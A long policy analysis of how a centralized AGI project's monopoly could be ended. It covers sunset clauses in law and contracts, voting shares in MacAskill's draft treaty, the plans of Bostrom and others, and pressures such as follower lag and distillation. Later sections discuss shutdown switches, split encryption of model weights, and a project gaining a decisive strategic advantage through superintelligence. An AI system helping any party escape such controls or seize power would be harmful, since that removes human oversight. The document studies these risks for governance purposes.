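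A US national emergency ends on each anniversary of its declaration unless the president renews it. To do so, the president only has to publish a notice and send it to Congress within the ninety days before the anniversary. If Congress does nothing, the emergency continues for as long as presidents keep sending notices. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and he and his successors had renewed it 46 times by November 2025. Around fifty emergencies are in force.

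Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a simple majority in both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an unrelated immigration case that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way, and in 1985 Congress changed the Act to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto. Since then, ending an emergency against the president's wishes has required a two-thirds majority in both houses. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress has succeeded once, in April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency a month before he had planned to end it.

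The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end. Congress ignored this duty for decades because doing so had no consequences. The House has also got around the Act's provision for a fast vote, which gives a committee fifteen calendar days to report a resolution to end an emergency. In March 2025, the House majority wanted to avoid voting on the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs, so it adopted a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count toward the fifteen.

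Section 702 and national emergencies both have expiry dates, but the effect of those dates depends heavily on what happens if Congress doesn't act. Forty-one of the 100 senators were enough to let Section 702 die, because they could refuse to end debate on a renewal. A president needs only 34 senators to keep a national emergency alive, because they can block an override of a veto of a resolution to end it.

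### The contract that was supposed to change when AGI arrived

Only one well-known agreement has used AGI itself as a trigger. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two agreed that Microsoft's rights would cover only technology from before AGI. OpenAI described this limit on a public page about its structure, where it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" and said its own board would decide when it had built one. The purpose was to keep the most powerful systems under the control of OpenAI's non-profit parent.

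The definition set the threshold at "most" work, which is much lower than essentially all of it, and the page did not explain who would measure this or how. OpenAI also stood to gain a lot from declaring AGI, because doing so would free it from obligations to its biggest investor. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to earn early investors roughly $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to measure, but it has little to do with what a machine can do.

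On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms in a joint statement. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. The declaration would also have much less effect. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run to 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft's exclusive rights, still depended on AGI.

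Six months later, on 27 April 2026, the companies dropped the trigger. According to their announcement, Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments, now capped, continue to 2030 regardless of its technological progress. Neither company had announced any ruling by the panel.

The companies had good commercial reasons for this. Each had billions of dollars depending on the meaning of a word they might end up disputing in court, and a date in 2032 is much easier to plan around. An expert panel would have stopped OpenAI from judging its own case, but the panel would still have had to apply a vague standard while two rich companies argued over the result. The clause, which OpenAI had presented as protection for humanity, also shows how easily an exit term can disappear when the people it is meant to protect are not parties to the contract and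 only those it inconveniences can insist on it.

This is limited evidence because it was a private deal between two companies, with no public power at stake. The clause was never triggered, so nobody knows whether Microsoft would have honoured it. Triggering it would have taken rights away from Microsoft and left OpenAI with more exclusive control over its best systems, so it would not have ended a monopoly. Companies also ordinarily renegotiate contracts by mutual consent, which is rather different from a government dropping a promise to its citizens or allies in the same way.

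### Why some clauses held

An automatic end date is useful but clearly not enough. National emergencies expire by default, but hardly ever against a president's wishes. In most of the cases where a clause held, someone who wanted the power to end could block its renewal. Section 702 lapsed this way. The contract giving the U.S. government its role in the internet's naming system also ran out this way in 2016, when opponents of handing over that role could not get another ban through Congress.

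Whether a deadline or sunset clause binds the people who write it also depends on who must agree to change it. The United States could not rewrite the Intelsat agreement alone, but OpenAI and Microsoft needed only each other's consent to change theirs. A legislature needs only its own majority, unless a constitution or treaty prevents the change. The House's rule about calendar days shows how little embarrassment a majority may feel about using that power.

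Whether a power is given up on schedule also depends on how much it is worth when the date comes. States abolished boards that had stopped meeting, and the United States gave up degrading the GPS signal once it had a better method. Such cases make up much of the apparent success of expiry rules, but they are weak evidence of what happens when a power is at its most valuable. Section 702 is the main exception because it lapsed while it was still valuable. That makes it more informative than dozens of defunct licensing boards, even if its lapse owed a good deal to bad luck for its supporters.

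Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was founded. People are also more willing to write an expiry date if they expect to lose power. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish malicious criticism of the government, expired on the last full day of John Adams's presidency. His party had written that date into the law, so if Adams lost the next election, as he did to Thomas Jefferson, his successor could not use the Act against them without passing it again.

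## What exit terms have been proposed for a centralized AGI project?

Few plans for a centralized AGI project explain how its monopoly would end. The most specific terms are in the draft treaty that William MacAskill published with Forethought in January 2026. They only set a deadline for agreeing on new rules, and those rules could preserve the monopoly. Other writers propose a safety test instead of a deadline, trust people to work out the next step once AGI exists, or don't address the question.

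The gaps in MacAskill's treaty mostly favour the United States. Some are probably oversights, since he offers the treaty as a plain-English sketch and expects many of its details to be wrong.

### A deadline for talks

The treaty would create an organisation called Intelsat for AGI. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose companies are essential to making advanced chips. Other governments, including China's, and the largest companies could join later. Member countries would need the organisation's approval for any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations.

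MacAskill describes this structure as interim, with "definitive arrangements" to follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The 2045 date would matter only if AGI arrived after 2040 or if the members could not agree that it had arrived.

The participants might well disagree about whether the project has achieved AGI. MacAskill's standard is especially high because the AI must also cost less than the people it replaces. A project could have enormously powerful systems for years while people still did a few kinds of work better or more cheaply. MacAskill would let an expert committee decide if necessary, but he doesn't specify who would appoint it. Appointing the committee is not on his list of major decisions, so it would presumably take only a simple majority of votes, which the United States would have on its own. The fixed date at least limits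 how long such a dispute could last, unlike the original clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, which set no limit.

Whether five years is too long depends on how fast AI changes the world. MacAskill considers a scenario in which American leaders take seriously the possibility of an economy that doubles every year. Such an economy would be 32 times as large after five years, and the government with the most control over the project might by then have little need to bargain with anyone. If AI matters only about as much as electricity or the internet, five years would be short and reasonable.

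The larger gap is that MacAskill sets no requirements for what the definitive arrangements must contain, whereas the founders of the original Intelsat set a few. A new treaty that banned rival projects for another century would therefore meet his deadline. The organisation could loosen its monopoly earlier by raising the limit on outside training runs, passing its intellectual property to private companies or publishing model weights, but the draft does not require it to do any of these things.

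### Fifty-two votes in a hundred

Members would vote in proportion to their ownership share. The United States would receive 52 percent, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. The treaty would reserve another 10 percent for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked member countries. Half of this would be split equally among these countries and half according to population. The organisation would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to later members, including companies.

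Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including treaty amendments, need two-thirds. MacAskill does not specify how members would approve the definitive arrangements, but these arrangements would presumably count as an amendment.

The members other than the United States would together hold at most 48 percent of the votes, so no successor terms could pass without American consent, even long after the deadline. A government with the power to block an agreement may not use it. The United States also had enough votes to block Intelsat's permanent agreement in 1971 and chose not to. But the other members would still have to persuade Washington to accept each loss of power.

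The United States might also be able to write the successor terms alone. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, which is just over two-thirds. It would have the same share of the votes on the first day, before the organisation had sold any of the 23 percent, assuming that unsold shares do not vote.

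It is also unclear whether the reserved 10 percent carries votes, because countries in good standing need not be members and MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If the reserved shares carry no votes, the American position is even stronger.

| Who has bought the 23 percent | US share of votes if the reserved 10 percent votes | US share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
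| Nobody yet, or only companies | 67.5 percent | 77.6 percent |
| Governments half, companies half | 58.8 percent | 66.2 percent |
| Governments all of it | 52.0 percent | 57.8 percent |

The United States holds at least two-thirds of the vote if there are 78 or fewer voting shares (52 ÷ 78 = 2/3). If the reserved shares vote, other governments could prevent this by together buying slightly more than 1 percent of the equity. If the reserved shares do not vote, they would have to buy more than 11 percent. A wealthy government that cared about the exit terms would therefore have good reason to buy early.

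This assumes that the organisation counts only voting shares. If the two-thirds threshold applied to all equity, the United States would need another 14.7 percent. The other founders together hold 15 percent, so the nine founders could amend the treaty by themselves if they all agreed.

MacAskill's main text contains a safeguard against American control that his treaty text omits. In the main text, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would then need the agreement of five other founders to change the treaty. A final treaty should include this safeguard, but it would only make changes harder to pass and would not help the other members impose an exit on the United States.

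Countries outside the founding group would have little influence. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board of governors. If every country were in good standing, even India, with nearly a fifth of the world's population, would receive about 0.9 percent of the equity from the reserved shares, so it would have to buy more to get a seat.

The draft has no provision for what happens if the talks fail. If the interim terms stayed in force, as the original Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its majority and continue to make ordinary decisions. If the treaty lapsed, half of the project's computing power would be in the United States with no agreement governing its use. Either outcome would be acceptable to the United States, so the deadline would put more pressure on its partners.

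A default that was unfavorable to the United States would change this. For example, the treaty could cut the American share of the vote to 40 percent at the deadline unless the members agreed on something else. The United States would then need the other members' consent to avoid losing power, so it would have a reason to bargain.

### What would end the monopoly in other plans?

MacAskill's companion note for Forethought, *AGI and World Government*, makes the general case for interim terms but doesn't draft any. Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features for an American government project cover pausing the work in much more detail than ending it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that AGI be built by one or more companies whose shares people and governments anywhere can buy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial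 Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI that surpasses people at every mental task. This is a ban rather than an AGI project, but its exit terms are the clearest example of a safety test.

| Plan | What would end the arrangement | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, draft treaty | Talks due within five years of AGI or in 2045 | Two-thirds of votes, and perhaps six of nine founders | Unspecified "definitive arrangements" |
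| Forethought, *AGI and World Government* | Renegotiation after a set number of years | The member governments | A better-designed government for the project |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | No exit terms, only rules for pausing | A technical board or the President can order a pause | The project resumes, or turns to diplomacy |
| Bostrom | No exit terms | Nobody specified | Whatever reforms later leaders choose |
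| Scher and colleagues | Progress on safety, for lifting the halt | Not settled, though a US-China council governs the agreement | Possibly a single, globally monitored AI project |

Hastings-Woodhouse sets no end date or handover terms, and she leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her paper. But she wants leaders to plan for the project's "end-state" from the beginning. The plan should explain how they would use a decisive advantage without violence and while letting rival countries keep their sovereignty. She accepts that this may be impossible, in which case the project should prioritize diplomacy over winning.

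Her rules would pause the project by default, whereas MacAskill's deadline has no such default. Before each of several steps, such as training a model or using it inside the project, technical staff would have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve the step. Otherwise, the project could not proceed. A similar rule for power could end the project's monopoly unless outsiders voted to renew it.

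Her board could not enforce such a rule, because its authority would cover only technical safety. She also suggests choosing its members roughly as the United States chooses its nuclear safety boards, so the President would nominate them. A board chosen that way may work well enough for judging whether a model is dangerous, but it would be a weak way of making a president give up control of one.

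Bostrom intends his model for an intermediate stage between the present and full superintelligence. He finds it very hard to imagine good government after that point, and hopes that by then leaders will see more clearly what is needed and have superintelligent advisers. He gives no date or test for when the intermediate stage ends, and proposes no terms for what follows.

Bostrom's model allows several companies to compete, in which case the gap matters less because there would be no monopoly to end. In his single-company version, the government could hold back competitors, waive antitrust enforcement and license only one company. It would also promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or make foreign shareholders sell. Bostrom wants these promises written into laws and treaties if possible, and would spread data centres across several countries to make seizure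 harder.

These protections address the real danger that a government might seize the company just as it became enormously powerful. But they could also protect the monopoly from a government that wanted to end it. The United States broke up AT&T by bringing an antitrust case, and a waiver would prevent a similar case against this company. The government could still regulate the company, including by forbidding unsafe products or halting the development of more advanced models.

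Selling shares widely might loosen control gradually without any deadline, but depending on the voting rules, a few founders could still run a company that millions of people owned. Bostrom gives an illustrative example with three classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1 percent of the shares belonged to the top class and the rest to the bottom one, that 1 percent would cast 91 percent of the votes (1,000 out of 1,099). Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread.

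### A date or a safety test?

Scher and colleagues want their proposed halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it. Researchers in alignment, who try to make AI pursue its makers' intended aims, should have years of success in solving the field's problems. Experts should agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. There should be strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Governments might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power.

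A test of this kind serves the purpose of a ban much better than a fixed end date would. Scher and colleagues doubt that a few years, or even a decade, would be enough to solve alignment. If a halt expired on a set date, companies could resume dangerous work even if no one had made it safe.

But somebody has to judge whether the conditions hold, and "established consensus" is open to interpretation. The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement, and Scher and colleagues deliberately require only a small number of governments to change it. The exit condition in the 1946 Atomic Energy Act had a similar weakness. Members of a halt would gain less by delaying its end than they would by prolonging a monopoly on AGI, because they could not build the most advanced systems either. But the halt would still preserve their lead over every other country.

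Under the final condition, a monitored global project, the halt might end with the start of a centralized project, which would need its own exit terms.

Choosing between dates and tests is easier if a treaty treats the project's powers separately. Ending the ban on rivals too early could be dangerous, so it makes sense to tie that to a safety test. Redistributing votes inside the project doesn't release any technology, so it can happen on a fixed date, which is much harder for the dominant member to put off. MacAskill's draft uses one deadline for the whole arrangement. A better version might change the votes on a set date and lift the ban only when an independent body was satisfied that it was safe.

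### Should governments wait until after AGI?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues for interim terms mainly on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to govern a world with AGI. If the first project became powerful enough to be effectively a world government, its founders would have designed that government in a hurry, before they understood the problems. People could do better later, with more thought and AI's help.

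The note recommends fixing each country's share of the vote so that no country could seize power by multiplying its citizens, since digital minds or new ways of producing children could make populations grow very quickly. But fixed shares could become badly out of proportion to the people they represented. Governments would need to revisit them, and it is hard to write a sensible formula for that now.

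However, waiting can rule out some deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some agreements benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter piece on the same argument, adds that deals made under this shared uncertainty tend to reflect mutual benefit, while later ones reflect bargaining power. For example, if two countries each think they have an even chance of leading in AI, both might willingly agree that the winner will share control. Once one of them has won, it has no selfish reason to offer the same terms.

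This is a serious problem for MacAskill's timetable, because members could settle the permanent terms up to five years after AGI, when the strongest would know exactly how strong it was. It is less of a problem if the American lead is already obvious when the treaty is signed, since settling the terms early would then make little difference. The 52 percent share suggests that MacAskill expects the United States to bargain from a strong position even at the start.

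Early deals can also be foolish. The shorter piece recommends requiring the parties to show that they understand what they are signing, limiting how much of their future resources they can stake, and allowing them to void deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made. The last safeguard would need careful drafting in an AGI treaty, because a government that regretted its promise to share power could claim it had been a mistake from the start.

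Governments could decide now who must approve the new terms and what happens if nobody agrees, and leave the design of the new institutions until later. The first two decisions don't require much knowledge of what the world will look like after AGI.

### Would the project still have the final choice?

The most serious objection to every plan in the table, as *AGI and World Government* itself concedes, is that a powerful enough project could choose whether to keep its promise.

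One reply is that a project run by several governments is less likely to abuse its power than a project run by one. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, another copy of the note, assumes in its footnotes that a democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of having authoritarian impulses. If *n* leaders would all have to cooperate to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all of them have such impulses is 0.2^*n*, or 0.16 percent for four countries.

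The result depends on how many governments have to agree. With six founders, the figure falls to 0.0064 percent, but if the United States can decide alone, *n* is one and the figure is still 20 percent. The calculation also assumes that the leaders are independent, although the same political movements often spread across several democracies and a dominant member can put pressure on the others. It covers only would-be autocrats, but several democratic governments might also want to keep a profitable monopoly past its deadline because it benefited their own voters.

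A more promising proposal is to give other parties some physical control before AGI exists. In the main text of MacAskill's plan, the leaders of all founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders could therefore decrypt the weights without the United States. Forethought presents both measures as protection against the United States seizing the project once it had created AGI, but neither appears in the treaty text.

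Bostrom suggests a switch that works more like a sunset clause. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries, the designers could require four messages. Stopping the machines would then take any six countries staying silent, which would leave only three messages. Bostrom intends this to protect foreign investors, but the same device could enforce a handover date. An American president can renew a national emergency alone, whereas the host of these data centres would need other governments to renew its permission to operate.

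Such devices have limits. A model normally needs its weights unencrypted while it runs, so once the founders had decrypted them, whoever guarded the machines might be able to copy them. A host government with enough time and the help of AGI might also find a way to bypass the switches. A working switch would stop the project but not transfer its abilities to anyone else. If hospitals and power grids depended on the project's AI, the project's partners would hesitate to use the switch.

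Security measures could also interfere with a shutdown. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres kept off outside networks to prevent theft, and notes that this rules out a remote shutdown device. In her plan, the President would order a halt through a designated person inside the project. Foreign governments would need either a protected connection, which thieves might attack, or their own staff inside American data centres.

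A reader's comment on *Thoughts on AGI and world government* proposes a more drastic exit, in which the AGI would delete itself after giving the government the means to stop anyone from building AGI again. But the government would then permanently keep the power to stop rivals, and outsiders would have to trust that nobody had saved a copy of the AGI.

It would still be difficult to get the United States to agree. MacAskill gives it a majority of the votes because he thinks the plan would not be feasible otherwise, and he argues, as part of his case to the US government, that the project would let the country "entrench its dominance in AI". He suspects that the United States would refuse the shared switches. As a milder alternative, he suggests that each founder own a fraction of the project's chips and be able to destroy that fraction if the others broke the agreement. If the United States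 owned the half of the chips on its own soil, the other founders could destroy the other half, but the United States could keep running its own.

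## Would the pressures that ended earlier monopolies work on an AGI project?

An exit term is only useful if something pushes the project to honour it. Earlier monopolists lost power because rivals caught up, the power was no longer worth much to their armed forces, they needed their partners, a court or legislature could force them, or a deadline arrived and nobody could agree on an extension. Each of these pressures would affect an AGI project somewhat, but most would weaken if the project's lead grew. Their strength therefore depends largely on whether leads in AI tend to grow or shrink.

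### What a growing lead does to a promise

Suppose the country leading in AGI promises its partners that in eight years it will accept 40 percent of the votes. Its bargaining power at that point is the share it could get if it had promised nothing. If this has fallen to 40 percent, the country loses nothing by keeping the promise. If it has risen to 90 percent, keeping the promise means giving up 50 percentage points, which the country will do only if breaking the promise would hurt it more through sanctions, lost trade or lost trust.

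Other countries would have to impose most of that loss, which gets harder as the leader's advantage grows. We can assume, very roughly, that they can make the leader lose at most an amount equal to their share of the bargaining power.

| Leader's bargaining power in year eight | Gain from breaking the promise | Largest penalty others can impose | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 60 | Yes |
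| 60 | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | Barely |
| 90 | 50 | 10 | No |

The promise fails once the leader's power passes 70 percent, the point at which *p* − 40 = 100 − *p*. The exact threshold depends on the assumption about penalties, but as long as other countries impose the penalties, a growing lead raises the gain from breaking the promise and reduces the penalty for it.

Intelsat was an easier case than an AGI project would be, because its founders expected the American lead to shrink. When the permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent in 1973, the United States held about half of the quotas, so the cap reduced its vote by roughly ten percentage points. A growing American lead in AI would weaken this reason to share control, as Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill acknowledge in Forethought's study of Intelsat. The United States might refuse to sign an agreement, or it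 might sign and later break it. The second outcome would be worse for the partners, who by then would have contributed their chips and expertise.

### Are rivals catching up?

The Soviet bomb ended the American atomic monopoly, and optical fibre took much of Intelsat's business. Neither change depended on US officials keeping a promise. Rivals could similarly weaken or end an AGI project's monopoly if they were close enough behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, and CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, have both measured how far behind the followers are.

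| Followers | Period | Lag behind the leading models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, which anyone can download | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter standard | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's own tests | April 2026 | About 2 months | CAISI |

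The last two rows describe the same Chinese model. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Epoch AI acknowledges that the figure for open-weight models probably understates the gap too, because these models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't release all of their best systems.

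Estimates can also become outdated quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that this model performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. In October the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind in such skills, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

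The trend is unclear. Open-weight models lagged by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, so the gap has widened slightly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sees cycles in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, then the others work out what it did and catch up. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag may grow to as much as nine months. So far the American lead has not shrunk steadily, as everyone expected the lead in satellites to do, but it has not become too large to close either.

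### What followers can copy

Trailing AI developers stay close to the leader partly by copying its work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

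They can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This takes little data. Distilling one of DeepSeek's models took around 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company use several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu, combined, so distillation probably wouldn't make up the whole difference.

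Distillation makes selling access to AI riskier for a monopolist than offering free GPS. Rivals can use a powerful model's answers to train their own, but they can't learn to build satellites from a GPS receiver. An AGI project that kept its promise to sell access widely would therefore help its rivals catch up, so it might restrict access to protect its lead. It could also stop its researchers from publishing or changing employers. The lags in the table come from a market in which companies sell their models and hire each other's staff, so rivals of a secretive project might fall further behind.

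Epoch AI thinks the US-China gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and because China will struggle to expand chip production quickly. It is less sure about the longer run, since Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services, and China's chip industry may eventually catch up.

Better algorithms could help either an AGI project or its rivals. Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model abilities. Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a tenth of the 10^27 limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, so a rival with equally good methods could build such a model without breaking the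 treaty. But the rival would have to copy those methods or discover them itself. Discovering them usually requires many experiments, which use most of the computing power that leading companies buy. Some methods also save more computing power in larger training runs, which favours whoever has more chips.

### When AI does the research

A lead could start to grow if the best AI systems helped their owner build better ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is probably more informative than the exact figure.

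Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

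With this acceleration, a follower can stay seven months behind the leaders and still face a growing difference in ability. If the leaders now progress twice as fast as before, a seven-month lag equals what used to be 14 months of progress.

How much of the acceleration comes from AI itself is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that METR attributes 80 percent of it to AI, but puts the share below half after allowing for the extra chips that a company would buy to test its researchers' additional ideas. He uses a simple model in which research labour, whether human or AI, and computing power both contribute to progress in software:

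progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

In this model, doubling both inputs doubles the pace. To double it with labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour (2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5). Tadepalli concludes that his result favours rules restricting research computing. Such rules would also give outsiders more control over an AGI project, because chips are easier to count than the contributions of its AI researchers are to measure.

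### Could one project leave everyone behind?

If a project gained a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals could do very little to make it keep a promise. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how a project might gain one. If researchers succeed in aligning AGI, the project's governing board decides what goals and rules the AI follows. The AI then speeds up AI research until it produces superintelligence, which is far more capable than people. Even rivals only months behind have nothing comparable when the project acts. The project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.

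The note describes these examples as speculative. Whether anything similar happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the fast period lasts, and how much of the work the project can do without outsiders. The note also covers less dramatic outcomes, in which AI progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, or the technology takes a long time to affect the rest of the world.

The formula for research gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of chips would slow a project. If the project had a hundred times as much research labour but no more computing power, software progress would be about 13 times as fast, not 100 times (100^0.55 ≈ 12.6). Even so, a seven-month lead at that pace would amount to more than seven years of progress at the old rate. However, nobody has tested the formula under such extreme conditions, and the need to run experiments might limit progress much more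 severely.

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued, most famously in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that progress comes from many small improvements by many organisations. If so, no single project is likely to overtake the rest of the world suddenly. Recent distillation and copying support his view to some extent, but they happened while people still did most of the research and companies sold their best models fairly freely.

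Leading in AI also doesn't guarantee the power to force other countries to obey. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and still could not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. The US arsenal was small, and a superintelligence might find better ways to apply pressure, but an AGI project would face governments with nuclear weapons and strong reasons to act before it was ready. Forethought's researchers think other countries might keep a balance of power by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips, though threatening war would be an extremely dangerous way to enforce an exit term.

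None of this rules out a decisive advantage, and a promise could fail with a much smaller one. In the bargaining example, the leader could break its word once it held 75 percent of the power, long before it could dominate everyone.

### Would AGI lose its military value?

The US government stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal after its military found a better way to deny the signal to enemies. An AGI project is unlikely to lose its military value in the same way. Forethought's Intelsat study predicts that AGI will help with intelligence analysis, strategic decisions, hacking, cyber defense, drone control, and military research. If one of these uses became obsolete, the others would still give the armed forces a reason to keep the project.

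The pressure might work better at getting a project to release its older models. Once the project had a much stronger system, the previous one would add little to its advantage, so it might give allies the weights or even publish them. Allies or the public would then have that model permanently, but the project would still control the newest system.

Even so, an older model can be dangerous. *Open-weight models* also lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that trails by six to seven months in hacking, produced working attacks on the Firefox browser. It built them for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A project could cite such results as a reason never to release anything. That argument would sometimes be right, so outsiders would struggle to tell caution from self-interest. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest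 that governments might be more willing to share if AI strengthened defences before it strengthened attacks, but the order is hard to control.

### Partners who make the chips

European governments had some leverage over Intelsat because the United States needed other countries' ground stations and radio frequencies, and later their continued membership. American allies are in a stronger position in AI because nobody can currently replace TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures advanced chips, or ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for manufacturing them. Forethought points out that the United States depends on both companies.

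But this leverage would weaken if the United States built its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI without buying more, since suppliers cannot take back chips already in American data centres. Allies therefore have the most leverage before the project has built up its supply, which is also when they know least about what they are bargaining over. They could protect themselves by supplying chips in stages, with each delivery dependent on the United States keeping an earlier part of the agreement.

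Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is a special case because it relies on American support against China, so it would hesitate to cut off chip supplies over a broken promise about votes. It also isn't one of the nine founding members in MacAskill's draft treaty.

Bringing suppliers into the project also changes their incentives. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* notes that a group of governments could include the whole chip supply chain, which would make the project harder for outsiders to threaten. The Dutch and Japanese governments might then use their leverage to win more votes or a larger share of the profits, but they would have little reason to end a monopoly that was making them rich. Intelsat's European members got the American vote capped in 1973, but Intelsat kept its monopoly on most intercontinental traffic for more than another decade. A project that depends on partners seems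 more likely to share decisions with them than to lose its monopoly.

### Who could take the project to court?

AT&T gave up its local telephone companies because the Justice Department had sued it and a judge seemed likely to rule against it. Congress put similar pressure on Intelsat by making its American licences depend on reform. This kind of pressure would work best on an AGI monopoly run by a private company. Forethought's researchers argue that the government of the company's country would start with far greater power than the company, could monitor it, and could take control of it by force. But a government that took control would hold the monopoly itself.

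A government project would have no comparable authority above it. In the United States, Congress could still cut its funding and courts could hear cases against it, though secrecy would make both harder. Congress's power over funding would also weaken if the project earned a large income from selling AI and the law let it spend that income freely. The Pentagon twice asked prosecutors, on security grounds, to hold back in their cases against AT&T, and it would have a much stronger argument for protecting an AGI project.

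Other countries would have even less legal leverage. They could write penalties into a treaty, but no international court could send officers into an American data centre.

A court or legislature would also need to know what the project was doing. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems and data, comparable to the access its own risk-assessment teams have. An AGI project could do the same. But METR's experience suggests that such access has limited value to the public if the project can redact the most important findings. A treaty should therefore give somebody outside the project the right to read and report the redacted findings.

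### Setting the date early enough

Section 702, the American surveillance law, lapsed in 2026 because its supporters could not get Congress to extend it. An AGI project's authority could end the same way if its founders required a broad vote to renew it. The date matters as much as the voting rule. Suppose the leader in the bargaining example starts with 50 percent of the power and gains five points a year. It reaches 70 percent after four years, when the others can still just about punish it, and 90 percent after eight, when they can't. So the leader would keep a promise to accept a 40 percent share if it came due in year three, but break the same promise if it came due in year eight.

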